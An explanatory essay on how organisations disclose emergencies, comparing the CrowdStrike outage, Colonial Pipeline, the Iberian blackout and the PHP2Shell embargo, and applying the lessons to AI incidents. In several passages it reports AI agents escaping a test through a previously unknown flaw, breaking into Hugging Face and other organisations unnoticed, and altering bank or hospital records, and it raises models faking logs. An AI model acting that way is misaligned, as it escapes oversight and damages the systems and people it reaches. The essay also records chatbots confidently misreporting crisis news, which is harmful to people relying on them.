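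CrowdStrike posted an alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), three minutes after it withdrew the faulty update. An hour later, staff added instructions for repairing a computer by hand, and they revised the alert another 13 times over the next day. But people had to log in to CrowdStrike's support site to read it, as the security trainer Ullrich pointed out in *Widespread Windows Crashes Due to Crowdstrike Updates* (2024). Anyone who called technical support heard a recording that acknowledged the crashes.

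The first reassurance that many people saw came from Australia. Cyber Daily logged a statement from the country's cybersecurity coordinator at 4:46 p.m. Sydney time (06:46 UTC). She attributed the outage to third-party software and said there was no sign of a cyberattack. The Express Tribune noted that she didn't name CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, posted his first public explanation shortly before 6 a.m. in New York, more than four hours after the company withdrew the update. He said that this was not a cyberattack and that the company had found the problem and deployed a fix. He did not apologize until later that morning (Fortune's *CEO at cybersecurity firm that caused a global outage forgot to apologize* (2024)). The word "fix" was a more practical problem, because a passenger who read it could easily have expected to fly that morning. Withdrawing the update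 protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had received it needed somebody to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. Encrypted machines might also need a recovery key.

While they waited, technicians shared their own repairs. Ullrich passed on a quicker method than the official one and warned that criminals seemed to be posing as CrowdStrike support. CrowdStrike later opened a public page with instructions. It published a preliminary review on 24 July and its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) on 6 August. A bug in its checking software had let bad data through, and the company had released the update to every computer at once without first trying it on a few. CrowdStrike was investigating itself, but it accepted the blame and gave enough detail for outside engineers to judge its explanation.

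### The delays compared

The table shows how long the public waited after the people in charge noticed a problem. For the blackout, the wait starts when the alarms failed, because that was FirstEnergy's first chance to notice.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to immediate cause | Detection to first public statement | Fullest early account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | About 90 minutes | Three months, for the blackout as a whole | Within hours, but after the power had failed | Final report, nearly eight months later |
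| WannaCry, 2017 | Hours at most for the first hospitals. NHS England heard at 1:06 p.m. | Hours | Hours | Audit report, five months later |
| Colonial, 2021 | Eight days from the break-in | Almost none for the ransomware. About a month for the likely way in | Later the same day | Senate testimony, a month later |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes at most | Also within those 78 minutes | More than four hours for the chief executive's post | Technical report, 18 days later |

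Organizations that diagnosed a failure quickly did not always explain it to the public quickly. CrowdStrike knew which file had caused its outage before most Americans woke up, but its chief executive took hours to say so publicly. On the Friday afternoon of the WannaCry attack, the NHS understood much less about what had gone wrong, yet some of its hospitals still told patients where to go.

### Not knowing, not saying and not advising

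These cases contain three different failures, and each needs a different remedy.

FirstEnergy's control room could not have warned anyone at 3 p.m. because the staff there thought the grid was fine. A legal duty to report would not have helped, but an alarm that went off when the alarm system failed might have helped a lot.

**Some operators had information that they did not share.** CrowdStrike had an explanation by 05:30 UTC but posted it where only customers could read it. FirstEnergy's IT staff did not tell colleagues what they knew, apparently because nobody had made it their job. Colonial deliberately hid its ransom payment. Publication rules can address secrecy, but better internal procedures would have helped more at FirstEnergy.

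**Some companies' statements gave people no usable advice.** Colonial issued regular, mostly accurate statements but didn't tell drivers what to do. Kurtz announced a fix in his post but didn't explain that many people would have to apply it by hand. A company that communicates this way may still satisfy every disclosure rule. Companies can fix this by deciding before an emergency who will need advice and who will write it.

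An organisation can fail in more than one way, and how a failure is classified depends on who needed the information. FirstEnergy as a company knew that its computers had failed, but its operators did not. In July 2026 OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and when it later disclosed the break-in, it left out the dates. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI detect the break-in, but the public would still have needed a fuller statement to learn the dates.

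### Would fuller information have reduced the harm?

Earlier warning would probably have helped in the blackout, provided that it reached the control room. If the IT staff had told the operators when the second server failed at 2:54, the operators would have had 71 minutes before the line failure that set off the wider collapse. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled cutting off 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41, and in the model this kept that line working. The cut would have been less than 2% of the demand eventually lost in the blackout. The model doesn't test whether the operators would have dared to make it. They had no simulator training for emergencies, and they would have been blacking out their own customers to prevent something nobody had yet seen.

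Telling the public at 2:54 would have helped much less. FirstEnergy's plans for electricity shortages included asking customers to use less, but this problem was an overload on particular lines. An appeal would have had to reach the right households and persuade them within the hour.

WannaCry is less clear, because shutting systems down may have protected some of the hospitals that did it. Until the researcher disabled the ransomware on Friday evening, an unprotected hospital that stayed online risked infection. The best advice would have been to keep using computers that had Microsoft's March update and disconnect the rest. Officials could have given this advice once they had identified the ransomware that afternoon, if they had had a working way to send it. It would have spared some trusts from switching to pen and paper, but it would have done little for a trust that didn't know which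 of its computers had the update, and the national bodies couldn't have told it.

By the time CrowdStrike withdrew its update, no announcement could prevent the crashes, but a public page at 05:30 could have shortened the recovery by giving technicians without a login official instructions sooner. Airlines could also have told passengers to expect a long wait. The page would probably have saved only a modest amount of time, since the slow part was repairing computers one at a time. Publishing the instructions openly would have done CrowdStrike almost no harm, because they revealed no weakness that an attacker could use.

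Colonial is the hardest case for anyone who favours telling people more. Drivers who heard about the shutdown bought fuel early and helped empty the filling stations, turning a slowly building shortage into an immediate one. A blunter statement on Friday, such as "we may be closed for a week", could have made the queues start sooner.

Saying nothing was hardly an option, though, because the pipeline has about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and fuel suppliers would soon have noticed that nothing was arriving. Drivers who filled up were also being fairly sensible. By Tuesday afternoon Colonial had delivered about 41 million gallons since the shutdown, less than a tenth of the normal amount, and a driver who waits while everyone else fills up may go without. Granholm's promise that the pipeline would soon be running gave people a reason to wait, but it didn't assure them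 that their local station would have fuel the next morning. As with the bank whose records an AI system has altered, an appeal for calm works better with a guarantee behind it. In this case, the guarantee could have been a limit on each purchase or a figure for how many days' fuel each area had in storage. Nobody tried either widely enough to show how well it would have worked.

Drivers would almost certainly have bought less fuel if they had been told which areas depended on the Colonial pipeline. Florida gets most of its fuel by ship, but drivers there queued anyway. Colonial included a map of its lines in its updates on 13 May, the morning after it began the restart.

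## What happens when news channels fail or carry falsehoods?

Colonial's map could help only drivers with a working phone. At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, and many people lost phone and internet service over the next few hours. An AI incident that hit a power grid or a mobile network could cut people off in the same way. A different incident could leave the channels working but full of claims that nobody can check.

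### How an emergency message reaches people

Cell broadcast is usually the fastest way to warn a whole district. A mobile mast sends one message, and every compatible phone within range shows it and sounds an alarm. The sender doesn't need anyone's number, and a busy network doesn't slow the message, because all the phones pick up the same signal. America's Wireless Emergency Alerts and Britain's Emergency Alerts work this way, as do most systems in the EU, which follow the EU-Alert standard. In April 2025 Portugal still relied on ordinary text messages, which a network has to deliver to each phone separately.

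| Channel | What it needs | Who can send | How people can tell it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast | A mast with power, and a charged phone on a suitable network | Authorised public bodies | Only by the look and sound of the alert |
| Radio and television | A studio and transmitter with power, and a battery-powered receiver in a blackout | Broadcasters. In the US, authorised agencies can also interrupt programmes | A familiar station or presenter |
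| Official websites and social media accounts | Power and internet access at both ends | Whoever has the password | A known address or verified account, unless someone has taken it over |
| Warning apps, such as Germany's NINA | The same, and people must already have installed the app | Authorised public bodies | The app itself |
| Chatbots | Power, internet access and the AI company's data centres | Nobody. The software writes an answer from what it finds | Links to sources, if people follow them |

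Authorities must identify themselves to the system before sending a cell broadcast, but the phone doesn't check where the message came from. In 2019 Gyuhong Lee and colleagues built a fake mast from cheap radio equipment and used it to send counterfeit presidential alerts to phones in a laboratory. They estimated that four such masts could reach 90% of the people in a 50,000-seat stadium. Faking an alert to a whole country would be much harder, because the attacker would need equipment near every victim.

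A working channel also does not help until someone decides to use it. During the floods in Valencia on 29 October 2024, the regional government sent its first cell broadcast at 8:11 p.m., when many of the more than 200 victims were already dead.

### Would an AI incident qualify for an alert?

Governments could send an emergency alert about an AI incident, because the rules mostly concern how serious a danger is rather than what caused it. The US Federal Communications Commission allows an "imminent threat" alert when people need to act immediately or within the next hour, the threat to life or property is at least significant, and the event is under way or more than 50% likely. Britain reserves its alerts for danger to life. EU law covers "imminent or developing major emergencies and disasters" and lets each country decide who sends the warnings.

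Contamination of a city's water by an agent would meet all of these tests. The altered hospital appointments would probably not meet the American and British ones, unless a missed treatment was about to kill somebody. This matters little, since the hospital can text its own patients without alarming everyone else.

The probability test is harder to meet. The alert that OpenAI's staff received on 19 July 2026 would not have met it, because they did not yet know what their agents had done. Many AI incidents will be this unclear in the first few hours. An AI developer also can't send a phone alert itself, so it has to persuade an authorised agency to send one, preferably an agency whose contact details it already has.

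### Spain and Portugal without phones

Mobile networks failed gradually on 28 April as their backup batteries ran down. Batteries on Portuguese masts last between two and eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal readings from phones to track the loss of service. Two hours after the power cut, a little over 10% of Portuguese users had no service at all, and by the evening more than a third had none. MEO, the operator with the most backup power, left about 16% of its customers without service at the worst point, compared with almost 70% at Vodafone and more than 90% at DIGI.

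For at least two hours, therefore, a cell broadcast could probably have reached most of the country, but the government was not prepared to send one. A year later, a parliamentary working group found that "intuition" had guided the official response in the first minutes, and a minister admitted that there had been no action plan for serious crises (dos Santos Cardoso and Palma, 2026, *It felt like the world was ending*). The group wants an alert system that doesn't depend on commercial mobile networks. Portugal's communications regulator has recommended cell broadcast (Review Energy, *Portugal's critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*), which does depend on them. The two proposals are compatible, because cell broadcast is useful while the masts have power and another system is needed once they lose it.

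Radio was the obvious substitute. Stations stayed on the air with generators, and people listened in their cars or gathered around old transistor sets. *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (CIS, 2025), a telephone survey of 1,752 people that Spain's state polling institute carried out over the next two days, found that 62% had listened to the radio during the blackout. Nearly nine in ten listeners thought the information was good. But many tuned in late. Only 17% did so within 15 minutes, and 36% took more than two hours. Half of all respondents had owned a battery-powered radio before that day.

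The survey also supports the view that panic is rare. About 78% of respondents said they had not felt afraid at any point, and 88% thought their neighbours had behaved well.

People were less satisfied with the government, and 60% called its information insufficient. Of those, 38% mainly wanted to know more about the causes, 26% wanted to know when the power would return, and 24% wanted officials to appear sooner. The interest in causes counts against the argument that the public can wait for attribution. But by the time of the survey, most people had their electricity back and no longer needed advice, so they were presumably judging the government rather than trying to protect themselves. Still, the answers show that people want to know the cause soon, even when it wouldn't change what they do.

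Spain plans to require mobile networks to keep working for at least four hours in a power cut, according to a Reuters story reposted on Slashdot. In the first year, they would have to do so for only half the population. Four hours would be long enough to send several warnings, but Portugal's networks were at their worst six to eight hours after the power failed.

### A cyberattack that nobody could rule out

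The first hoax, a fake CNN article, appeared on Facebook at 12:56 p.m., 23 minutes into the blackout. In it, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supposedly blamed a Russian cyberattack. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es found that the article later circulated in English, Polish, Russian and Indonesian (*Disinformation about the blackout went around the world*). The Commission's denial was on Spanish radio by 2:30 p.m. (Maldita.es, *No, Ursula von der Leyen no ha dicho que el apagón se*, 2025). That was quick for a large bureaucracy, but copies of the article kept spreading.

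The second falsehood spread at about 4 p.m., when several respected news organisations reported that REN, the Portuguese grid operator, had blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon". They relied on a Reuters alert that Reuters later withdrew. REN said the next day that it had never made the statement (Jones (2025), in *Iberian Peninsula blackout sparks spread of false theories online*). According to Maldita.es, the BBC and Sky News had still not corrected their articles on 7 May.

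Radio carried the story too. A researcher in Madrid for EU DisinfoLab (2025) heard a presenter attribute the blackout to "induced atmospheric vibration" and imply that it was deliberate. Some stations said the power would be back within ten hours, and others said it might take a week. Listeners had no internet connection to check these claims. Having one good channel is much better than having none, but if everyone depends on it, they are all exposed to its mistakes.

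On 29 April the Spanish grid operator ruled out a cyberattack, while Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez refused to rule out anything and a court began looking into possible sabotage. CIS found that 27% of people suspected a deliberate act, such as a cyberattack. It would be unfair to blame hoaxes for all of that suspicion, since the prime minister himself had not ruled out a cyberattack.

The Spanish government's report ruled out a cyberattack on 17 June, seven weeks after the blackout (AP). The final report by a 49-member panel of European experts came out in March 2026, nearly eleven months after the blackout, and attributed it to many interacting technical factors (ENTSO-E (2026)). Sánchez was right not to rule out a cause before anyone had checked, but the government could have said more about who was examining which systems, what they had found so far, and when they would report.

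### Chatbots that get the news wrong

The main problem in Iberia was a lack of channels, but in most recent crises people have had plenty, and AI has helped to fill them with falsehoods. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a study of this in February 2026. It reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident. It identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related "information threats", such as faked images and networks of automated accounts, had played a role (Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

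Chatbots can mislead people without anyone intending it. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) explains that a chatbot has to search the web for anything more recent than its training data. In the first hours of a crisis, much of what it finds is rumour and viral posts, some of them made with AI. The chatbot then tends to give a confident summary instead of saying that it doesn't know.

Chatbots can mistake real footage for fake and fake images for real. Grok, the social network X's chatbot, called a genuine police video of a London protest fake, in a claim that got two million views. It also called a fake image of the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach in Australia authentic (The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*). When asked about genuine footage from Bondi, it said the scene showed a cyclone and corrected itself only when a user challenged it, according to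 The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. In an emergency, dismissing something genuine may well be the worse mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) warns that people who know fakes exist may hesitate over a real warning.

The number 15 shows that misleading AI content was present in many crises, but not how much difference it made. These chatbot errors all come from Grok. Other chatbots may do better, but when the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions in 2025, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Today's models are much more capable and probably make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect model can't report a fact that nobody has published.

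CETaS also worked with Demos, a British think tank, on workshops in which 30 experts invented four crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one, a bank run. Hostile states spend months undermining confidence in British banks. Then small but real thefts from accounts come to light, and people take them as proof of a cover-up. Faked videos of trusted financial figures add to the alarm, and customers rush to move their money, overwhelming the banks' systems. When one bank needs emergency support, the public sees this as confirming the rumours.

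The experts set out to imagine things going wrong, so the exercise can't show how likely such a run is. But part of it has already happened. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. The rumours were believable because the bank's share price had been falling. If an AI agent had altered some balances, a hoaxer's claims would be even more believable, and a bank that denied everything would be lying.

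### When the chatbot's maker is the company in trouble

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Nobody outside these companies knows how many of these users ask about the news. A Reuters Institute survey put the share of people who use AI for news at about 7% in June 2025. Michigan Public (2025) noted that chatbot makers had not shared any data of their own at that point. The share has probably risen since. If one in twenty of OpenAI's weekly users asked ChatGPT about an emergency, that would be 60 million people.

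Some of them would be asking about an emergency that the chatbot's own maker had caused. The answers could be wrong or incomplete even if the company did not tamper with them. Anyone who asked ChatGPT on 17 July 2026 whose agent had attacked Hugging Face could not have got the right answer, because OpenAI did not yet know. Later, when a company knows more than it has published, its chatbot can normally draw only on the published part. But the company also decides how its chatbot handles sensitive subjects, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being cautious or protecting itself. Colonial and CrowdStrike had no such influence over what people heard about them.

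The service might also be unavailable. Shutting down a model that is behaving dangerously may be the right thing to do, but it would remove a source of information just when users wanted one. They could turn to a rival's chatbot, unless both depended on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and X for several hours. In another of the Demos scenarios, a foreign power deliberately exploits this kind of dependence.

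### Outsiders who notice first

People often learn of a failure from sources with no official role in it. The best-known is Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints. When Spanish mobile networks failed in May 2025 and the 112 emergency number stopped working in some regions, journalists used Downdetector to establish that the trouble began around 5 a.m. (ITPro's *Telefónica resolves Spanish mobile network outage*). Cloudflare and Ookla, which owns Downdetector, measure networks directly, and both published data on the Iberian blackout within days (TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*).

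These observers are good at detecting outages but poor at identifying their causes. When AT&T's network failed in the US in February 2024, Downdetector also received many complaints about Verizon and T-Mobile. Both companies said their networks were working and that their customers had probably been trying to call people on AT&T. During the Cloudflare fault, Downdetector was hard to reach because it used Cloudflare. Cloudflare's own engineers also misjudged the cause at first, suspecting an attack when their status page, which ran on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time.

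Direct measurements take longer to interpret. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a study which found that a second, previously unreported power failure, inside a large data centre, disrupted global internet routing even more than the Iberian blackout did.

Among outsiders, independent researchers and victims such as Hugging Face have the best record on AI incidents, though most of the organisations that Claude models had broken into did not notice. An outage tracker would not help with such break-ins, because it can show that a chatbot has gone down but not that an agent is reading someone's files.

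### Warnings, signatures and corrections

CETaS wants chatbots to show a pop-up during a crisis, warning users that they can't rely on the answers while events are unfolding. This would be easy and honest, but somebody has to decide when a crisis has begun, and a company should not make that decision about its own incident. A general warning also gives people no information about the incident, so they would keep searching. It would be better to show the latest official statement in full above the chatbot's answer, with the time it was issued. A link wouldn't be enough, since few people in the experiments on AMBER Alerts clicked on one. *A system under strain* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, proposes that Britain require large platforms and AI systems to keep crisis communication plans, subject to outside audit and testing. Full Fact also wants published thresholds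 for when these platforms and systems must give reliable information more prominence.

Digital signatures and similar markers could help people and software check who issued a statement. They would have been useful against the fake CNN article, and against the invented REN statement if newsrooms had checked for a signature. But a signature proves only where a message came from. Hawaii's false missile alert came from the proper authority, and the hackers who announced explosions at the White House used the Associated Press's real account. People listening to a car radio also can't check a signature. It is simpler to tell people in advance where the official statement will appear. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, government department websites were the only institution on the list that more British adults trusted than distrusted for accurate information. Twenty percent trusted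 AI tools.

The evidence is strongest for quick corrections, though it comes from a few cases. After the 2024 Southport murders, a parliamentary inquiry found that the lack of facts about the suspect allowed misinformation to grow, and riots followed. When a car hit a crowd at Liverpool's football parade in 2025, the police quickly announced that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man, and CETaS believes this helped to prevent unrest (News Sniffer's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK*). The comparison suggests that quick corrections help, but it may overstate how much, because the truth in Liverpool happened to contradict the rumour. A prompt statement that confirmed people's suspicions might not have calmed anyone.

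AI could speed up corrections too. Stockwell mentions DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. In a trial with 2,000 believers, it reduced their confidence by 20%, in some cases for two months. DebunkBot relied on established facts, which may not exist in the first hours of an incident. Until they do, a correction has to come from someone who knows whether the claim is true, as REN knew whether it had made the statement attributed to it. REN denied making the statement the next day. A press officer with a satellite phone and the numbers of the main radio stations could have issued the denial that afternoon, and the stations could have read it to listeners who had heard the original claim.

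## When is it right to hold information back?

REN lost nothing by denying a statement it had never made, but for other organisations, speaking during an emergency is a risk, and sometimes it is also a risk for the people they are trying to protect. An exact account of a break-in can help the next intruder, and news that a bank is in trouble can make the trouble worse. Because these are good reasons for silence, organisations that only want to avoid embarrassment also cite them.

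### Keeping a flaw quiet until there is a fix

The best-developed case for secrecy comes from software security. If a researcher announces a flaw in a widely used program, most users can do nothing about it until somebody writes a fix, while attackers can start exploiting it the same day. Researchers and software makers therefore keep the flaw private until a fix is ready and then publish it, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately reports the flaw to the maintainers, who confirm it and write a fix. They give the fix early to the companies that distribute the software, under an embargo that requires the companies to keep quiet until an agreed hour.

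The parties mostly settle the timetable between themselves. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) leaves it to the maintainer and the reporter, and advises maintainers to promise only what they can deliver. Without a deadline, a company could leave a flaw unfixed for years, so many researchers set one. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally publishes the details after 90 days if there is still no fix.

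The argument applies directly to some AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July through a previously unknown flaw. If OpenAI had described the flaw before anyone repaired it, human attackers could have used it too.

But withholding information until there is a fix assumes that a fix will come. Programmers can repair a line of code, but there may be no known way to stop a model from faking its logs. A company that waits for a fix before disclosing this behaviour could wait for years while its customers go on trusting the logs.

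### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Researchers had used AI to find the flaws, so the case is a good test of whether people can still keep flaws like these secret, although it was not an AI incident because no AI system had caused harm.

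| Date (UTC) | What happened | What an ordinary website operator could know |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A security audit turns up one of the flaws, but work on a fix stalls | Nothing |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports the flaws to PHP | Nothing |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit them | Nothing |
| 20 October | A forum post leaks their existence, and PHP confirms that a fix is coming | PHP had a serious problem, and the fix would arrive the next day |
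| 21 October, 07:41 | One company, Chainguard, publishes fixed software early | The same, unless they used Chainguard's version |
| 21 October, 13:30 | PHP releases the fixes | What to install |

The years of delay after 2024 had little to do with protecting users. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and every possible fix risked breaking other software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree. Secrecy made the deadlock easier to tolerate because users didn't know enough to complain.

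The ten weeks after Calif's report were used much better. PHP's maintainers publish source code, and the fix had to go through all the organisations that turn it into the versions people install. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz contacted big cloud hosts that the maintainers didn't know, and Cloudflare and others prepared filters to protect sites that would be slow to update (Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Eventually, close to 100 companies were keeping the secret.

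Details of critical PHP vulnerabilities leaked on 20 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes a post on the forum Hacker News that gave the flaws' official reference numbers, the affected versions and a publication date of 22 October. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. PHP's maintainers brought the release forward by a day, but they could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it.

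The official warnings that evening were surprisingly good. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), from the team that handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, contained no technical details because none were public. It told organisations to find out where they used PHP, prepare to install the fix, and consider disconnecting exposed applications if they couldn't install it immediately. It also gave the hour the fix would be released. That covers most of what a first statement needs. However, CERT-EU took the list of affected versions from the leak, which is awkward for supporters of the embargo.

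### Nearly six hours early

Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, published its fix nearly six hours before everybody else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said several security companies had already confirmed attacks, and that the usual guidelines allow early release when that happens. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that they had seen only people "probing, trying to exploit". The two also disagree about whether Chainguard gave proper notice. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with the Foundation, arguing that somebody is always probing, so Lorenc's standard would justify breaking any embargo.

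On balance, Chainguard's early release of the fix looks like a mistake. Amazon's record of an attempt on 17 October gives Lorenc's case a little support, since it suggests that somebody outside the group already knew about the flaws. But an early fix protects only the people who can install it, and most of the world's PHP users still had nothing to install. Attackers could also compare Chainguard's new version with the old one to see what had changed.

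For public warnings, a smaller detail in Lorenc's account matters more: a vague hint about where to look was apparently enough for Chainguard to find the flaw. On 16 October a researcher told the company only that something was coming in PHP. That night, its staff found the flaw themselves by giving an AI model a basic instruction to look for serious vulnerabilities. Chainguard has expert staff and its own tools, and it sells security, so it may be making the work sound easier than it was.

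Software maintainers sometimes announce that a critical fix is coming without describing the flaw, which gives users time to prepare. In October 2022 the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, gave a week's notice of such a fix, and companies could use the week to work out where they ran the software. PHP's users needed that time too. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that operators spent release day finding out whether they ran PHP at all. But if attackers with AI can turn a hint into a working attack overnight, a week's notice is probably too long for flaws like these. A few hours may be the most notice the public can safely get, with earlier private warnings for hospitals, power companies and others that need longer.

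### Did people overreact?

On 21 October, organisations took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Dutch authorities, a Finnish government job site and the European Patent Office restricted services. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation also limited access. The US National Security Agency urged operators to disconnect anything they had not fixed (Rijo, *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*, 2026).

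Attempted attacks rose sharply once the fixes were out, but *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported only "limited success". By 26 October, attackers had got into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported a mass attack (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries.

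Whittaker (2026) admitted in *PHP had a rough week for security* that he had expected a wave of hacks. When it didn't come, he credited the embargo, which largely held, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or hysteria. Nobody can say how many sites attackers would have broken into if the owners had left them online. But disconnecting a job site for a day does little harm compared with losing the applicants' data, so the precaution looks reasonable given what people knew that morning.

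The danger also continues after a fix is released. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive one, Greig reported. Publishing the details on 21 October showed attackers how to attack those systems, whose owners were not going to use the information. Maintainers could reasonably publish the fix first and a full description of the attack some weeks later, though nobody can keep the details secret until every unpatched server is retired.

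### Operations that publicity would ruin

Police sometimes need to keep an operation secret because the criminals could learn of it from the news. From July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware group. It quietly gave decryption keys to more than 300 organisations under attack, which saved them an estimated $130 million in ransoms. The FBI announced the operation only after seizing Hive's servers in January 2023. An earlier announcement would have alerted Hive and ended the supply of keys.

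The same reasoning worked out badly in July 2021, when another group, REvil, locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya. The Washington Post later reported that the FBI had obtained a key and held it back for almost three weeks, partly because it was planning a strike against the group. REvil went offline before the strike happened. Meanwhile, businesses rebuilt by hand the files that the key would have unlocked. FBI officials said they had also needed to test the key, which is a fair reason for some of the delay but not all of it.

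In the Hive case, the victims got what they needed while the operation stayed secret. An agency tracking whoever stole an AI model could likewise keep its investigation secret and still tell a hospital that its bookings are wrong.

### What the government would not publish

National security is a harder reason to check because outsiders can't see the evidence. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About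 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

Nobody could hide the withdrawal from the models' users, who lost access for 19 days. Users mainly needed to know whether to recheck work the models had already done and when to expect the models back. Officials or Anthropic could answer both questions without revealing a secret. To answer the first, they could say "This does not affect work you have already completed," if that were true.

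There is a reasonable case for withholding more than that. If government testers publish a finding that a model is unusually good at attacking power grids, hostile states learn what to try with the models they have. That risk justifies keeping test results secret, but not which models the government tests, who decides, what standard a model has to meet or how a company can appeal. Yet in early November, nearly five months after the withdrawal, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public therefore could not check whether the decision had followed the rules.

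### Wrong culprits and bank runs

Waiting to confirm a cause is usually sensible. After bombs killed more than 190 people on Madrid's trains in March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque group ETA within hours. The evidence soon pointed to Islamists, and many voters felt misled when they voted three days after the attack. In an AI incident, naming the wrong developer could do that company lasting damage and leave the AI agent responsible running. But this justifies withholding only the cause. Spanish officials could have told people which stations to avoid without mentioning ETA.

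Financial trouble is different because news of it can do the damage. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued for days to withdraw their savings, until the government guaranteed the deposits. In the autumn of 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent up to £61.6 billion to two much larger banks, RBS and HBOS. It told the public in November 2009, after both had repaid the money, and neither had suffered a run like Northern Rock's. The comparison supports temporary secrecy, though imperfectly, because by late 2008 the government was also openly rescuing banks.

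However, because of the secrecy, Lloyds shareholders voted in November 2008 to take over HBOS without knowing about its loan from the Bank of England. A bank whose AI agent had altered balances also couldn't keep the problem secret for long, because customers can read their own statements. It would have perhaps a few hours to arrange a guarantee before announcing both together.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and the reward for silence

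A full account of an AI incident may reveal how an unreleased model works or what is in a company's private tests. Revealing the tests is a serious concern because a model exposed to the answers can pass without having the ability being tested. But the public needs almost none of this detail. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was still useful after OpenAI removed non-public information from it.

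Lawyers object more generally that anything a company announces in the first hours can be cited in a lawsuit, and that an honest guess that turns out wrong can look like a lie. If the company then pays damages, its staff and shareholders suffer because it spoke openly.

Medicine offers some evidence on whether disclosing errors costs more than withholding them. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters after the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospitals were at fault, though other things were changing at the same time. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) found that laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court did not generally reduce malpractice claims, so Michigan's offer of money may have mattered as much as its honesty.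 A company that admits its AI agent wrecked somebody's records but refuses to pay for the repair shouldn't expect the same fall in claims.

Hiding an incident can also have legal consequences. In 2016 hackers took the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with US states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal inquiry.

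But Uber got caught. Suppose disclosing an incident will certainly cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it will cost $100 million if it comes out. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. For an agent that leaves no obvious trace, the chance may well be lower. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed. Near misses inside a company have no outside victim, so fear of exposure is weakest for the events that only the developer can see.

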